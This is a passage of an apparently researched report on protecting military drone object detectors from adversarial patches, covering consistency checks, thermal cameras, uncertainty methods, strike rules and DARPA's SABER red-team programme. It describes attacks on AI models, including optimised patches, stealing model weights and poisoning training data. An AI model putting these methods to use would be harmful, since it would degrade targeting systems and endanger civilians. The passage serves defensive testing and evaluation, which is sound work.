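A defender can check successive video frames for implausible changes, such as a truck that disappears for a second or suddenly shrinks. These checks need little computing time when they use only the bounding boxes the tracker already produces. They are weaker against an attacker who knows about them. In the FlyTrap study, patterns adapted to evade the checks got past one almost every time and another about half the time.

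GuardAI compares two results from the same frame instead. One network draws boxes around objects, and another labels every pixel. For each box, the software looks up the most common pixel label inside it:

consistency = boxes that match their pixels ÷ all boxes

The check scores each frame by the share of its boxes that match, so a frame with nine matches out of ten scores 0.9. Pikoulis and colleagues found that attacked images often scored much lower, even when the detector's accuracy had barely fallen, but they do not report a detection rate. The check needs no retraining, but a drone with only a detector would need a second network.

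The check starts from the detector's boxes, so it can miss a vehicle that the detector has missed. If a pattern hides a truck from the detector completely, there is no box to compare with the pixel labels, and the other vehicles in the frame may still give a perfect score. To catch this, the software would also have to search the pixel labels for vehicles without boxes. Pikoulis and colleagues have not yet tested the check against an attacker who tries to keep the boxes and pixel labels in agreement, and they call this the most critical next step.

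### Adding a thermal camera

A thermal camera provides a second image that ordinary paint affects much less. GuardAI ran one detector on visible drone images of vehicles and another on thermal drone images of the same vehicles. When two bounding boxes overlapped by at least half, the software kept only one; otherwise it kept both.

The published precision and recall allow a calculation of what each arrangement would find if there were 100 real vehicles in view. The images contained artificial noise:

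| Camera | Real vehicles found | False detections | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 60 | 40 | 20.3% |
| Thermal | 91 | 46 | 27.5% |
| Both | 93 | 87 | 28.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the thermal camera alone. Combining the two cameras adds two correct vehicle detections and 41 false ones, because the rule keeps both cameras' false detections. A rule that required both cameras to agree would remove many false detections, but an attacker could then hide a truck by fooling only one camera.

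Unlike adversarial training, adding the second camera does not reduce accuracy on clean images. Savva and colleagues report that it raised mAP on these images from 39.9 to 53.3 per cent. Under noise, they report 16.2 per cent for the visible camera alone and 20.9 per cent for both. These scores are lower than those in the progress report, but both sources show an improvement with the second camera. The camera adds expense and weight, and the second detector takes extra time.

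Random noise is more like a sensor fault than an intelligent opponent, so Pikoulis and colleagues also tried a patch whose shape a program had optimised against both detectors. The program scored each shape by how well it fooled the detector it fooled less, which kept the program from concentrating on the easier one. The patch defeated each detector and the combination, although it affected the thermal detector less. An attacker would still have to reproduce the patch on a real truck.

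### Estimating uncertainty

A model can be wrong and still give a high score. An uncertainty estimate is a separate number that should rise when the input is unfamiliar. In one approach, evidential learning, the model gives an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability:

uncertainty = number of classes ÷ (number of classes + total evidence)

With three classes and 27 units of evidence, the uncertainty is 3 ÷ 30 = 0.1. With only three units, it is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, which could be high enough to stop the drone from acting.

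GuardAI's researchers at the University of York have developed several such methods. C-EDL alters copies of the input in ways that should not change the answer, and raises the estimated uncertainty when the model's results for them conflict. GuardAI (2026) announced that C-EDL cut the share of attacked inputs that the model accepts by up to 90 per cent, and the share of unfamiliar inputs by up to 55 per cent. Those are the best cases across several image collections. If a drone ran five copies one after another, Scaleout's processing time would rise from 30 milliseconds per frame to 150.

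Another method, GUIDE, trains a small additional model on the internal features of an existing model, which stays unchanged. Savva and colleagues report that GUIDE accepted at most 5 per cent of attacked images and at most 8 per cent of unfamiliar ones, but also rejected about 13 per cent of ordinary images. The tests used photographs of everyday objects, house numbers and weeds.

These methods classify whole images, but a drone has to detect objects within them, which is harder. If its detector draws no box around a truck painted to fool it, there is no detection to mark as uncertain. Rejecting uncertain targets protects civilians, but it also protects painted trucks, whose crews want the drone to leave them alone.

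### GuardAI's drones: measured results and plans

So far, GuardAI has measured its patch, purification and thermal defences on stored images. It has tested map matching against satellite photographs using pictures from real flights. The team flew a DJI drone over the University of Cyprus campus, then added errors of up to 10 metres and 15 degrees to the recorded positions. In the three published examples, the position error fell from 7.5 to 5.6 metres, from 7.3 to 0.9 and from 8.7 to 3.3. In the third example, the heading error fell only from 14.6 to 13.1 degrees.

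This method could expose a false satellite signal that shifts a drone by a few metres. But it starts from a nearly correct position, so the tests don't show whether it could help a drone that has drifted a kilometre off course.

The project's claims about resilient drones are still design goals, because the defences have not yet been tested together in flight. Savva and colleagues plan to fly drones over populated areas while other team members place patches on the ground, tamper with the images and jam the radio links. They intend to measure how quickly the system responds and how often it raises false alarms or misses an attack. A planned "defence recommender" would choose a defence according to the threat and the available computing power, and another module would compare views from several drones.

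### Rules for when a drone may strike

An operator can also limit the damage from a mistaken detector with rules that need almost no computing power. The simplest is to require several detections before the drone acts. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector recognises a plain military truck in 90 per cent of frames and a painted one in 50 per cent, and mistakes a civilian lorry for a military truck in 10 per cent. If the frames are independent and the drone examines five of them, these are the chances that each vehicle becomes a target:

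| Detections required | Plain military truck | Painted military truck | Civilian lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | More than 99.9% | 96.9% | 41.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 50.0% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 18.8% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 3.1% | 0.001% |

On a road with 200 civilian lorries, the drone would wrongly select 82 under the loosest rule, between one and two if it needs three detections, and almost none if it needs four. But requiring four detections instead of three also cuts the painted truck's risk of being selected from 50 to 19 per cent. A modest pattern therefore protects a truck far better under a strict rule than under a loose one, and a force that wants to avoid killing civilians has to accept this or find a better detector.

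Real frames resemble each other, so the rule works less well in both directions than the table suggests. Spacing the five frames half a second apart would give more varied views, and a drone searching at 20 metres a second would fly 40 metres between the first frame and the last. Repetition doesn't help against a good decoy, which looks like a truck in every frame.

Under an abort rule, the drone breaks off its approach when the tracker's score drops, the target's box jumps or two sensors disagree. A reconnaissance drone loses little by turning away, but a one-way attack drone may be lost. A targeted crew that learns what triggers the rule can also trigger it on purpose. The rule needs a deadline, because a drone that aborts 20 metres before impact can hardly change its path.

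Limiting strikes to a permitted area protects people outside it only if the drone's position estimate is accurate. If the area is five by five kilometres and the estimate may be wrong by one kilometre, the drone has to keep one kilometre from every edge to be sure of staying inside. That leaves three by three kilometres, or 36 per cent of the area. As De Cubber described, limiting the target classes lets a military truck escape by losing the visual cues that mark it as military.

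Human confirmation is the strongest safeguard against false targets while the vehicle has a link to its operator. DARPA demonstrated this check with four driverless ground vehicles at Fort Knox in October 2026. According to OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, the operator received each detection as a cropped image, and the leading vehicle stopped halfway up a hill to wait for orders. Because the operator sees only cropped images of what the system detects, this check catches false detections but not vehicles the system missed.

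Pressure to act quickly can weaken the human check. At an exercise in Morocco in May 2026, a US officer told CBS News (2026) that AI had helped his team reach one targeting decision in three minutes instead of the two or three hours it might once have taken. A person approved that target, but three minutes leave little time to question it.

Using different detection models across a fleet limits how many drones one adversarial pattern can fool. If two drones with different detectors can exchange results before a strike, they can also check each other's detections. This exchange requires a communications link, but checking the signature on the model file before launch does not.

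### SABER: a red team for autonomous vehicles

Laboratory tests of defences have the same weakness as laboratory attacks, because the researchers choose both the attack and the system it targets. The US military's main public attempt to change this is DARPA's SABER programme, which pays a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous vehicles on a test range. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that earlier researchers mostly had complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings.

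Bastian's call for proposals divides the work. Several companies develop attack tools, and one contractor combines these into a toolkit. A government team plans the exercises and carries out the attacks, while existing government research projects provide the vehicles. The tools fall into four groups:

| Tools | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical | Glare-resistant printing for patches, light projection |
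| Adversarial AI | Patterns that allow for distance, viewing angle and weather |
| Cyber | Stealing the model's weights from a vehicle, altering stored training data |
| Electronic warfare | Emissions that subtly disturb several kinds of sensor |

The red team starts without passwords, pre-installed backdoors or model weights and must gain access itself. It may hack a vehicle to alter its model, but attacking the steering directly doesn't count, because that would bypass the AI. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will compare several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box". The red team must deal with more than one sensor and will also test poisoned training data. Its success depends partly on how much it worsens the decisions of the person supervising the vehicle.

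The programme does not cover improving the vehicles, although the red team will share its findings with their developers. It also will not provide a measured comparison of defences.

The programme lasts 24 months. After four months of preparation come nine months of exercises with ground vehicles and nine with rotary-wing drones, each with four experiments of about a week. Fixed-wing attack drones like the Hornet are not part of the plan. DARPA scores the red team with

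effectiveness = 1 ÷ (θₚ × P + θₜ × T + θ꜀ × C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to between 0 and 1. The θ values are weights. DARPA expects the score to rise by 10, 20 and finally 40 per cent over each exercise.

A higher SABER score doesn't necessarily mean more damage. With illustrative weights of 0.6 for performance and 0.2 each for time and cost, an attack that leaves the vehicle at 90 per cent of its normal performance and has a time and cost of 0.5 each scores 1.35. If the same attack were much quicker and cheaper, at 0.1 each, the score would rise by 28 per cent to 1.72, even though the vehicle's performance would be unchanged. Readers of any SABER result will therefore need the performance value, P, by itself to judge the danger.

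DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Neither announcement contains results. If the 24 months began with the BAE contract, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. If they began with Kitware's, both exercises would run three months later.

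The public may learn little even then. Participants in the exercises need a secret-level security clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication.

Other trials were less specialised. Cooper (2024) reports in *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* that Australian scientists simulated electronic, electro-optical and navigation attacks on British and American robotic vehicles in South Australia in late 2023. A Pentagon official called the trial rigorous red teaming, but the article gives no measurements. The 2026 Fort Knox demonstration had simulated enemy targets, and Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* mentions no attempt to deceive the vehicles. DARPA planned another test with soldiers for December.

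### What official rules require

Bastian writes in the call for proposals that the US military has well-established procedures for testing cybersecurity under operational conditions, but none as mature for attacks on AI. SABER is meant to provide a model for such procedures. Bastian told SIGNAL Media (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*) that SABER's partners include the Pentagon's office for operational testing, Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, through which its results could enter official practice.

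General requirements already exist. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 calls for realistic tests to show that autonomous weapons work against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The directive binds the department's own organisations, but it is not law, and the department can rewrite it. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued an internal directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI include testing for safety, security and robustness, but they are a political commitment that leaves the details to members.

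Technical standards are mostly voluntary and bind a manufacturer only if a law or contract refers to them. GuardAI's *D5.4* (2026) singles out ISO/IEC 24029-1 and 24029-2 as directly applicable to testing neural networks in safety-critical systems. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods, which can prove that no change below a chosen size will alter a model's output. Such a proof is useful against faint digital noise, but painting an object changes its image far more than any limit for which a proof is practical. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist adversarial examples, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

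None of these documents, as issued, sets a pass mark for resistance to adversarial patches or painted vehicles. The officials who write each drone's test plan decide whether it must detect vehicles altered in these ways.
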